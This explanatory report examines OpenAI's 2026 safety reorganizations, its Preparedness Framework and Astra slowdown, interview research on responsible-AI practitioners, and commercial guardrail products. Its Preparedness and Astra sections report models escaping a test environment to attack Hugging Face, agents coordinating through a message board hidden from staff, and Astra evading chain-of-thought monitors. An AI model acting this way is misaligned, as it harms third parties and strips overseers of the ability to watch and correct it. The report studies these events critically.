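In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that week of plans to leave. Maxwell Zeff of WIRED, who saw the memo announcing the change, wrote that Saachi Jain would run Safety Systems temporarily and report to Glaese. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

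Chen gave speed as the reason for the reorganization, writing in the memo that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened. Chen told WIRED that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The argument is close to Sarah Bird's at Microsoft and has the same weakness. If releases come too fast for a separate safety team to keep up, a company can bring the team closer, as Chen proposed in the memo, or slow the releases.

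OpenAI moved its safety staff into research, whereas critics usually describe safety staff being moved into product teams. But OpenAI's research organization trains the models that the company sells, so in practice the move resembles embedding safety staff in a product team. The new head of safety is an alignment researcher rather than a product manager. Critics cited by TNW worry less about her background than about her position, since a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a model than one that reports separately.

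### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team had changed leaders several times before the summer of 2026. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release, and led it until July 2024, when OpenAI reassigned him to research on reasoning. The Information reported that his new role did not appear nearly as prominent. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and left the post in early 2025 to become, by his own description, an intern on a team building healthcare applications. A spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that preparedness work was distributed across several teams, with all governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

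The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and handed its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. Scandinaro stayed but moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which summarizes that report, quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman explaining the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

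OpenAI denies that it disbanded anything. On 18 August a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". TNW added this denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

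Both accounts describe almost the same arrangement, in which one person is responsible for biological risk and another for cyber risk, but they differ over whether those people still make up a team. That matters less than whether anyone below Jain, who also oversees the rest of safety, is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole, as Scandinaro was. OpenAI's statement mentions nobody in that role. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in 2025, then gone back to a single leader within a year.

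### What "Critical" means

The Preparedness team's main product was the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI first published in December 2023. It sets out how the company will track dangerous abilities in its models and respond when they appear. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High needs extra safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs safeguards during development.

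For cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities "of all severity levels" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

Under the framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Taken literally, *specified* means OpenAI could resume development once it had written them down, although Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI reads the policy as requiring the company to put the safeguards in place first. The framework is voluntary, but EU law now requires leading developers to have some policy of this kind.

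The dispute over the threshold started before OpenAI applied it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought this already looked Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but saw room for argument, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the exploits covered "all severity levels". That objection applies only to the first route. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the attack was new. OpenAI later said that it had rated Sol as High, and did not name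 the unreleased model.

### The August slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. This might have been the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, but weakened the promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on.

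OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Superalignment had reportedly failed to get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for research. These are shares of different totals, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI finds it easier to devote computing power to safety work when it needs that work to keep training models.

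Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the halt. OpenAI restarted the big run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organizations got it first, that paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own models the same week. By the end of the month OpenAI (2026) was also using Astra to run its always-on personal agents, called Dots. OpenAI had never announced an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot work out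 how many days the slowdown delayed the release. The big training run was for later versions of Astra, so the version released in September did not depend on it.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and warned other customers that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, gave the models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Not all of the improvement came from the slowdown, as OpenAI credits much of Astra's better behavior to long-running projects.

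Astra, however, is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. Two weeks earlier, it had named monitoring as one of three safeguards its approach relied on. The framework has a written threshold for cyber abilities, and OpenAI slowed down when Astra approached it. OpenAI's posts mention no equivalent limit for a model that is becoming harder to monitor.

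The episode is evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure can still act on a safety finding. OpenAI gave up research time and accepted a product that annoys some customers. The episode is a weaker test of whether safety decisions survive restructuring, because it came only about a week after the reported split of Preparedness. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the split, so the people who knew how to run the evaluations were probably still there. A better test will come in a year or two, once those people have moved on.

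The slowdown is also weak evidence against the critics of commercial safety work, who expect companies to keep acting on harms that outsiders notice. An AI model hacking other companies is such a harm. When OpenAI acted, the attack on Hugging Face was in the news and the Trump administration was drawing up a process for testing models before release. OpenAI might have slowed Astra without this outside attention, because its framework required it to. But holding back a model over a harm that no outsider was watching would be stronger evidence against the critics.

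### One accountable team or several owners

A central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. A cyber specialist who sits with the engineers training a model can ask for a change before the design is fixed. TNW, which criticized the split, acknowledged that many security organizations have distributed their work for this reason and considered it an improvement.

OpenAI's earlier safety arrangements also had gaps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been cooperating for months through a message board that staff did not know about, and for much of that time Preparedness had a single leader. OpenAI has since said that it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It is not public whether the team was supposed to monitor test environments, but having one team for catastrophic risk didn't ensure that somebody did. In earlier years, outsiders and staff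 also didn't always know who was responsible. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", so even insiders found it hard to know what OpenAI had promised or whether anyone had done it.

The case for a single team is that some risks span several subjects, and that it is clearer who is to blame when something goes wrong. Suppose a model is fairly good at escaping from test environments and fairly good at improving its own training. The cyber lead and the self-improvement lead might each correctly rate it just below the threshold in their own area, even though the combination makes the model more dangerous than either rating suggests. A single team would be more likely to notice this. Under OpenAI's arrangement, noticing it is the responsibility of Jain, who also has to think about every other safety problem.

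A single team also gives regulators, reporters and employees somebody to hold responsible for a bad decision. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow Astra. If it releases the next model with Critical abilities too early, the public may not learn whether a subject lead objected. The outside assessors OpenAI has since let work inside the company could make that easier to find out.

Companies can place specialists among the engineers and also give one named official the power to stop a release. Jain may have that power, but OpenAI hasn't said so, and she reports to an executive who is also responsible for research.

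### Timing and cause

Several things happened to OpenAI at once in the summer of 2026.

| When | Safety teams | Models and security | Business leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 6 July | Safety teams move under Glaese; Heidecke and Achiam announce departures | Release of GPT-5.6 | Fidji Simo, second to the chief executive, gives up her full-time role |
| Late July | Preparedness splits up, according to the Financial Times | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | |
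| First half of August | The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, leaves | OpenAI slows Astra | The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and a former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announce departures |
| Second half of August | OpenAI denies disbanding Preparedness | The largest training run restarts | |
| Early September | | Release of Astra | |

By July OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which is the most obvious commercial explanation for the changes to its safety teams. Some evidence supports this explanation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI called the Preparedness change streamlining. But the same drive for focus also ended Sora, OpenAI's video app, and commercial executives were leaving alongside the safety leaders, including the head of sales in the same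 month. This suggests that OpenAI was not singling out safety. A source told Axios that the departures were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

OpenAI merged safety into research before it told the public about the Hugging Face attack, so public alarm can't have caused the merger, though executives may have known of the attack earlier. The 2026 listing is also a poor explanation for why OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness two years before. In both cases, OpenAI closed the team after its leaders resigned, which suggests a more ordinary cause, since managers often break up a group whose leader has left. But this doesn't explain why the leaders resigned. Leike left over products, and Brundage left partly over limits on publishing.

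Altman has offered a reason for the departures that is unrelated to revenue. "My vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, he told the New Yorker, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. According to Tech Brew, the magazine drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and accused him of repeatedly setting aside safety commitments he had championed in public. If a clash of outlook with the chief executive drives people out, a lab with no customers might lose them too. An important group of safety researchers left OpenAI over such a clash before ChatGPT existed and founded Anthropic. But OpenAI already had commercial ties by then, having taken a billion dollars from Microsoft and begun selling access to its models.

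## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Unlike OpenAI's departing safety leaders, most people who work on responsible AI never explain their experiences in public. Researchers have been interviewing these practitioners since about 2019, usually without naming them. The interviews cover details that a reorganization memo leaves out, such as who has to persuade whom before an engineer spends a week on a fairness problem.

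### A review of 161 studies

The broadest account of this research is the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and general databases by keyword, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies with participants from industry and stopped collecting in August 2025. Five of the nine authors are at Microsoft, and all nine have published papers that met the criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work. Neither connection seems to have made them lenient toward companies. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, which Deng and colleagues call perhaps the most salient challenge in the field.

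Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some papers combining methods. Researchers observed and questioned practitioners as they worked in only three papers, and ran controlled experiments in only two. The literature therefore provides much stronger evidence about what practitioners say about their work than about what happens to the product afterwards.

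The review has two main findings, which are in tension. The first is that responsible AI has become a profession. In studies from before about 2022, motivated individuals mostly did fairness testing on the side. Developers found biases "by happenstance", and some were told by their employers to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than look for harmful bias. From 2023 onward, researchers increasingly met people with dedicated jobs, in-house testing routines and software toolkits that they actually used. Some developers now tested for fairness out of habit.

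Training and support have also not kept up, so a company can have a specialist, a toolkit and a checklist and still get a worthless result. More than 120 papers report that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise for it. In one study, developers who worried that a model might discriminate by sex deleted the column recording it, although a model can often infer sex from other data. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

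The professional routines spread in the same years that Microsoft, Google and Meta were closing or moving central teams. Practitioners describe more regular testing in that period, which is a point in favor of people like Sarah Bird, who expect safety work to achieve more near the product. But ChatGPT also made AI's failures famous in those years, and the EU was writing its AI Act. A review of separate studies can't isolate the effect of each.

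Practitioners also report shortages of money and staff. According to the review, responsible AI staff often have to work within schedules and budgets set by the teams building models and features. In two studies, from 2024 and 2025, practitioners blamed superficial bias checks on a lack of time. Senior people, including some who lead responsible AI work, tend to hire for product and model development first. Some practitioners said this led colleagues to avoid the field and choose better-funded projects.

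Practitioners at startups reported less room than those at large companies for checking bias and explaining a model's decisions, largely because their companies were trying to survive. Large companies had dedicated teams. This complicates the case for keeping such work close to the product, since nearly everybody at a startup already works close to it. The comparison is rough because startups also have less money, but it suggests that being close to the product does little good unless somebody has paid time for the work.

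### Turning a harm into a business problem

Suppose a specialist finds that a photo search works badly for users with dark skin. The specialist can't change the code, so they must first ask the product manager, who has more requests than the engineers can handle and ranks them by what they do for the product. Unfairness has no obvious place in that ranking, so the specialist argues instead that the search fails for part of the market, that it may break discrimination law, or that a journalist could reproduce the problem in five minutes. If one of these arguments persuades the manager, they assign an engineer to fix it.

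This is the negotiation behind the "minimum viable ethics" that Ahlawat and colleagues describe. Restating a problem as a quality defect or a publicity risk probably affects the repair as well as the decision to make one. An engineer can close a quality defect when the average score recovers, or a publicity risk when the embarrassing result stops appearing, without anyone having to check whether the search now works for the people it failed.

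Practitioners were making business arguments for responsible AI before the generative AI boom. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Some would ask in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterward. One participant took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

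At several organizations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed, and their findings led the organizations to set up full-time responsible AI teams. The volunteers hoped to spare their employers a bad outcome, and some risked their careers to do it.

Customer demand can be even more persuasive, because the money is immediate. Deng and colleagues treat it separately from arguments about reputation and long-term profit. They cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers showed they wanted more transparent systems. These studies are some of the best interview evidence for selling responsible AI. Without those customers, staff would have had to justify the same work by a benefit several years away.

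The review also reports warnings about relying on such arguments. Two of the studies it covers describe organizations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did not address the underlying harms. Another found companies that applied ethical practices only when they suited the business. Practitioners in many studies also said that arguments based on profit tend to produce superficial compliance.

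No one knows how many harms go unaddressed at this stage. The closest thing to a count comes from a survey of algorithm auditors cited by Ali and colleagues, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure would include auditors whose recommendations were mostly adopted, so it doesn't measure the share of recommendations that went unimplemented.

### What performance targets reward

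A company can approve of responsible AI work and still give its staff incentives to do other work. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed most commonly said their employers measured them on delivering work that brings in revenue. Those inside product teams often had to express their results in standard measures, such as clicks, new users or churn (the share of customers who leave). Eleven of the 26 interviewees did responsible AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and many volunteers at one organization had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

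Churn can miss a fault that affects a small share of users. A hypothetical product has a million users, 3% of whom normally leave each month. A fault affects 20,000 of them, and their monthly churn rises from 3% to 5%. The company loses 400 extra people, but overall churn rises only from 3% to 3.04%, a change most dashboards would round away. If the 20,000 have no alternative and stay, the fault does not affect the figure at all. The target is too imprecise to detect this group, so the company can overlook them without anyone deciding to.

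Some interviewees in that study thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than missing ones. They also said that qualitative research got low priority because engineering teams often lacked the skills for it, and that employers rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not a problem needed one.

Academic targets also distort the work, so commercial pressure is only part of the explanation. One interviewee said that a real problem in a product may not be novel enough for a paper, and that privacy rules can prevent researchers from publishing the data. Researchers who want to publish therefore have a reason to avoid studying some of the harms in a company's own products.

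Performance targets do lead to useful work when a company sets them for the right things. Documentation is the clearest case in the review by Deng and colleagues. Before about 2022, practitioners seldom recorded how they built and tested a model, because nobody rewarded them for it. Several recent studies found companies that had made good evaluation records part of some employees' performance targets, and those employees kept up the records even though the work was laborious. Some of the companies in Ahlawat's study had gone further with their automatic fairness tests.

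Written records are among the easiest things to count. Practitioners in recent studies worried that documentation was turning into a compliance exercise. A documentation target can ensure that somebody describes a model's failures, but the product team may still ship the model unchanged.

### Goodwill and the launch date

Ethics staff without formal power depend on product managers' cooperation. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. They borrow the term "decoupling" from research on organizations, where it means that an organization's official policy and daily practice diverge. For example, a head teacher can announce a new way of teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone uses it.

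One interviewee, who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, said that everybody was happy to help, and interviewees in general didn't describe product teams as hostile. The trouble came later, when helping would have required product teams to give something up. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's article about the study, *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), lists several ways a product could launch without proper review. Some product teams didn't want to work with the ethics team, which had no authority to insist. Others involved it so late that there was time for only a few of the necessary fixes. Some thought fairness would reduce user engagement. Sometimes the manager in charge refused the ethics team's request for a delay.

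Reorganizations make this dependence worse. An ethics worker may spend a year building relationships with responsive managers, then lose most of those contacts when the company reorganizes. The interviewees also lost track of what earlier teams had learned. Any transfer between divisions, including the ones at Google and Microsoft, can therefore do damage even if no one loses their job, because much of the ethics workers' influence depended on personal relationships.

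A responsible AI specialist embedded in a product team doesn't need to be invited in, but the manager who can refuse a delay is then the specialist's own manager and may also write their performance review. Interviews with people outside product teams can't show which effect is larger.

Sanna Ali's preferred remedy is more bureaucracy. At some companies, the product team fills in an impact assessment while the product is still an idea, and the ethics team reviews it. If the use is sensitive, such as decisions on bail or sentencing, and could treat some groups unfairly, ethics staff work on the project throughout. Ali told Stanford HAI that this might give staff more resources and authority, though a product team could still complete the easy steps and skip those that require hard thinking. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a policy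 brief based on the interviews, also argues that regulation could give leaders a reason to put ethics first and could protect workers who raise problems.

Researchers have recorded fewer accounts from product managers. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) includes comments from product managers at Microsoft. One wanted the company to be more willing to slow down for privacy and security, even if that meant losing an early lead in the market. Another wasn't very worried about privacy or content moderation because they considered Microsoft's controls solid. The first manager sounds much like an ethics worker, while the second left these concerns to others, though both comments are more about the managers' own use of AI tools than the products they ship.

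### Researchers who leave it to the product team

The people who invent the technology also tend to leave its harms to others. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024) is based on interviews in the summer of 2023 with 25 researchers who had experience at 12 technology companies, ten of which had at least 25,000 employees. Their work ranged from computer vision to hardware security, and nearly all were still in industry. Two of the three authors work at Microsoft Research, and the third was an intern there. They recruited participants partly through their own contacts.

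Many participants thought product teams were responsible for assessing harm, for practical reasons. Some didn't know whether a product team would ever use their work, because teams in the same company had signed non-disclosure agreements with one another. Others knew their work would be used but had no say in how. A researcher working with a team on a recommendation system wanted to sit in on early meetings to flag problems, and thought it unfair to expect researchers to repair harms when product people misused their work.

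Together, these studies describe three groups that each have a sensible reason to leave harms to another. Researchers leave them to the product team. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* found that product managers, especially at larger companies, often believe a responsible AI team has already dealt with them. The responsible AI team has the expertise but frequently lacks the authority to change the product. A harm can therefore pass through all three groups without anyone deciding to accept it.

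The same interviews contain some of the strongest evidence that distance from commercial pressure does not by itself make researchers attend to safety. Many began to think about harm because their work might become a product. One who works on reinforcement learning said the team had been "just doing [their] own thing" while the work was theoretical, and started to ask what could go wrong when its systems went into products. Several researchers who had little contact with product teams rarely considered the effects of their work and saw no need to. Launch deadlines cut reviews short, but those reviews might not have happened at all if no launch had been planned.

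However, participants who thought about harm because of a product often considered only existing customers and intended users, and left out other people the technology might affect. Critics of commercial safety work predict a narrow focus much like this, and it occurred here among researchers who had never joined a product team.

Practitioners also described pressure to release products quickly. One group built a computer vision algorithm that recognized only two genders. They wanted to address that before releasing it, but felt pressure from the product manager to get it out. Another researcher worked on models that write descriptions of images. By the time the paper explaining the models' limitations had passed peer review, the product team had built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal. The researcher concluded that papers and guidelines were the wrong way to reach product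 teams, and that compliance programs, or even the teams' own performance targets, would work better.

Some practitioners kept quiet about possible harms. A junior researcher working on face-swapping thought about how people under 18 might misuse it but said nothing, not wanting to be a "buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged the whole group from raising possible harms with managers. Such layoffs can therefore mean that a company hears about fewer problems from people who were never on the ethics team.

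Commercial pressure didn't explain all of the neglect. At first, 23 of the 25 confused the effects of their research on society with ordinary research ethics, such as protecting participants' privacy. One computational biologist could think of only one possible misuse, bioweapons, and wasn't concerned, reasoning that building one would take a lot of resources and the government would notice. A university researcher could hold the same view, and better training would probably do more to correct it than changing who researchers report to.

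### Missing comparisons

Interviewees describe events from their own position. An ethics worker may say that a manager refused a delay because of the launch date, while the manager may remember weak evidence and a problem that affected very few people. The studies seldom include both accounts. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have mostly talked to engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers, and much less to the executives, lawyers and product managers who also shape these decisions.

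The findings also depend on who agrees to talk. Many of the people whom Ali and colleagues approached declined, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most secretive employers are probably underrepresented. This could bias the findings in either direction. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those who lost the worst arguments may have signed a non-disclosure agreement when they left. Rakova and colleagues found participants through other participants, who are likely to recommend colleagues with similar views. They also excluded people whose jobs were purely research, whereas Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan recruited only people who publish research, so differences between the two studies' findings may just reflect their participants' jobs.

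Agreement among the 120 papers that mention low priority is also weaker evidence than agreement among 120 independent studies would be. Responsible AI is a small field, so the same person may have taken part in several of the studies, and outsiders can't check because participants are anonymous.

The largest gap is the lack of before-and-after comparisons. Rakova's interviewees were already describing revenue targets, short schedules and unpaid work in late 2019, before most of the moves at Microsoft, Google and Meta. Embedding since 2020 may have eased or worsened these problems, but it can't have created them. They seem to come from working in a company that sells software.

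A few studies compare practitioners' views over time. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and returned to the same people in 2023, when they said that others now treated AI ethics as more important. Following the same people is better than comparing two different groups, but their answers are impressions, and the study had no matching group at companies that had stayed the same. A 2024 survey found that more practitioners considered fairness important than in a 2019 study, but the two studies recruited people differently.

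A proper test would follow product teams for a year before and after they gained an embedded safety specialist, and compare them with similar teams that didn't. It would record how many harms each team found, what share it repaired and how long the repairs took. Companies probably already hold much of this information in the systems where engineers log faults, but getting access is difficult. Deng and colleagues call access to practitioners a significant constraint on this kind of research.

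They also point out that most of the literature concerns older, predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and recommend that researchers study labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their August 2025 cutoff came before OpenAI's 2026 reorganizations and Google's latest transfer. We can therefore learn very little from interview research about the labs where the stakes may be highest.

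### What practitioners value and what the public values

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca et al., 2022) surveyed 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important than the public did, and emphasized different ones. This gap between practitioners' priorities and the public's matters if commercial pressure pulls safety work toward what customers notice.

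*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI agents, summarizes a survey in which the public and crowdworkers stressed safety, privacy and performance, while practitioners were more likely to stress fairness, inclusiveness and dignity. It also notes that the survey's format reveals little about why people chose as they did. Practitioners may rate safety, privacy and performance lower because they care less about them, or because they know what each one takes to build.

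The result complicates the argument of critics of commercial safety work. If embedding and selling push companies away from fairness and toward safety, privacy and reliability, then, judging by this survey, companies would be moving closer to what the average American asks for. An ethics team that spends most of its time on fairness may be defending something its members value more than the public does.

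Women and Black respondents, though, rated responsible AI values as more important than other groups did. A company that follows the average customer could therefore give these values less weight than the people who care most about them would, and those people may also have the most to lose. Jakesch and colleagues were surprised to find that people with more liberal politics, rather than people who had experienced discrimination, were more likely to prioritize fairness in particular.

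Practitioners' priorities may also have changed over time. Deng and colleagues compare four surveys, in which practitioners ranked fairness and transparency fairly high in 2022 and 2023, but below reliability, safety and accountability in 2024 and 2025. Four surveys of different people in different settings are too few to establish a trend, although the difference and its timing fit the shift that critics of commerce describe. Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to context and sampling. Even if priorities did change, the cause could have been new models, since chatbots that invent medical advice make reliability seem more urgent.

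The customer for a safety product is usually another company with its own idea of what counts as harm, not the public in these surveys.

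## How safety products work and which harms they score

Technology companies gave away their early tools for checking whether AI systems treat groups of people fairly. The safety products they sell today mostly check whether text is offensive, dangerous or likely to leak a secret.

### From free toolkits to paid services

Miro Dudik of Microsoft Research started Fairlearn in 2018 as software to accompany a research paper. It offered an algorithm for reducing unfairness in models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, Dudik and Hanna Wallach then tried to adapt the research for industry and found that few practitioners had this problem. Most first needed help finding out whether a model was unfair at all. The developers made assessment central to the toolkit, and staff from Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building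 models, joined them in 2019. Sarah Bird of Microsoft led product development of both Fairlearn and InterpretML, a free toolkit that explains how a model reaches its predictions. Bird and others who want safety work close to the product would expect researchers to correct their agenda in this way after contact with users.

IBM released a rival toolkit, AI Fairness 360, in September 2018. Its first version collected nine algorithms from researchers across the field. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* says the toolkit targets models that place some groups at a "systematic advantage" and others at a disadvantage. Both companies later gave up some control of their toolkits. LF AI (2020), a foundation for open-source AI software, took in AI Fairness 360 and two other IBM toolkits. Fairlearn moved to community governance in 2021, though Dudik is still one of its nine maintainers.

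Two of these three toolkits are still active. Fairlearn had seven releases in 2020 and has had one or two a year since 2022, most recently in June 2026, according to the version history in piwheels' *fairlearn*. InterpretML added support for a newer version of Python in March 2026, according to *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026). AI Fairness 360 looks dormant. The last version in piwheels' *aif360* dates from April 2024, and ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry, *github.com/Trusted-AI/AIF360*, still listed that version as the latest two years later. Release counts are a rough measure, since a mature package needs fewer changes, but Fairlearn got more attention while Microsoft was building it up.

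The paid services have a different origin. Microsoft launched Azure AI Content Safety in May 2023, and Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* compares it with Azure Content Moderator, an older service that returned yes-or-no results for things like profanity. Content Safety therefore continues the business of policing online posts. Microsoft left its fairness toolkit, Fairlearn, to a community rather than turning it into a paid filter. Some of the people who worked on Fairlearn did move to newer products, however. Mehrnoosh Sameki, who co-founded it, later led Microsoft's tools for evaluating generative AI.

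In *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, Zarfati (2023) advertised the product almost entirely in business terms, arguing that harmful material could make users lose trust in a brand, damage its reputation and cost the company money. Ethics staff used the same arguments with their own product managers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a similar product called Bedrock Guardrails, and Google Cloud sells Model Armor. OpenAI offers its moderation service free.

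These services have become cheap. Microsoft launched at $0.75 per 1,000 text records, and Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide to Azure costs, gives the current rate as $0.38. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* lists a limit of 1,000 characters per record and a free allowance of 5,000 records a month. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced a price cut for content filters, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, which implies an earlier price of $0.75. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month. A token is about four characters.

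At these rates, screening a million 200-character messages would cost about $380 with Microsoft, $150 with AWS if each message counts as one unit, and $5 with Google. Fairlearn is free to download, but a company that uses it needs somebody to gather the data, choose the measures and interpret the results. For a firm with no safety staff, that work can easily cost more than the paid services.

### How a guardrail handles a message

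When a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot, the guardrail checks it before the AI model receives it. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the message against every filter the bank has switched on, running them in parallel to save time. If any filter flags the message, the chatbot returns a prepared refusal and the message is not sent to the model. Otherwise the model writes its answer, and the guardrail checks that too. It can pass the answer unchanged, replace it with the refusal or mask part of it, such as an account number.

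Each filter for harmful content contains a classifier, a model trained to recognize particular kinds of text. Zarfati demonstrated Microsoft's classifier with a sentence, half in English and half in French, about twisting a man's arm and punching him unconscious. The classifier scored the sentence 4 for violence on a scale from 0 to 6, and 0 for hate, sexual content and self-harm. The software then compares each score with a threshold the customer chose. Zarfati had set the violence threshold to low, and a 4 counts as medium, so the sentence failed.

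What happens after a product flags a message also depends on the customer. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that Model Armor can block the message or record the problem and let the message through, and recommends starting with recording to learn how often the filter would interfere. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

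Microsoft's scores measure severity, or how bad the text is, while those from AWS, Google and OpenAI measure confidence, the classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to belong in a category. A mild but unmistakable insult would get a low severity score and a high confidence score.

Vendors also use the setting "High" in opposite ways. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest filter, which blocks even text that the classifier only weakly suspects. At Microsoft and Google, a "High" threshold catches only the worst or most certain cases. A firm that moved from AWS to either rival and kept its settings on "High" would go from the strictest option to the loosest. Microsoft's documentation appears to have the labels backwards, since it describes the threshold that flags the most content as the least restrictive.

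### Who pays for the errors

Every threshold is a choice between two kinds of mistake. Suppose a company receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and can choose between two settings.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful messages it catches | 90% | 70% |
| Share of harmless messages it wrongly blocks | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages blocked | 900 | 700 |
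| Harmful messages let through | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Harmful messages as a share of all those blocked | 8% | 41% |

The strict filter correctly allows 99% of harmless messages, yet more than nine in ten of the messages it blocks are harmless. Harmless messages are so common that the 1% it wrongly blocks (9,990 of 999,000) far outnumber the harmful messages it catches (900 of 1,000).

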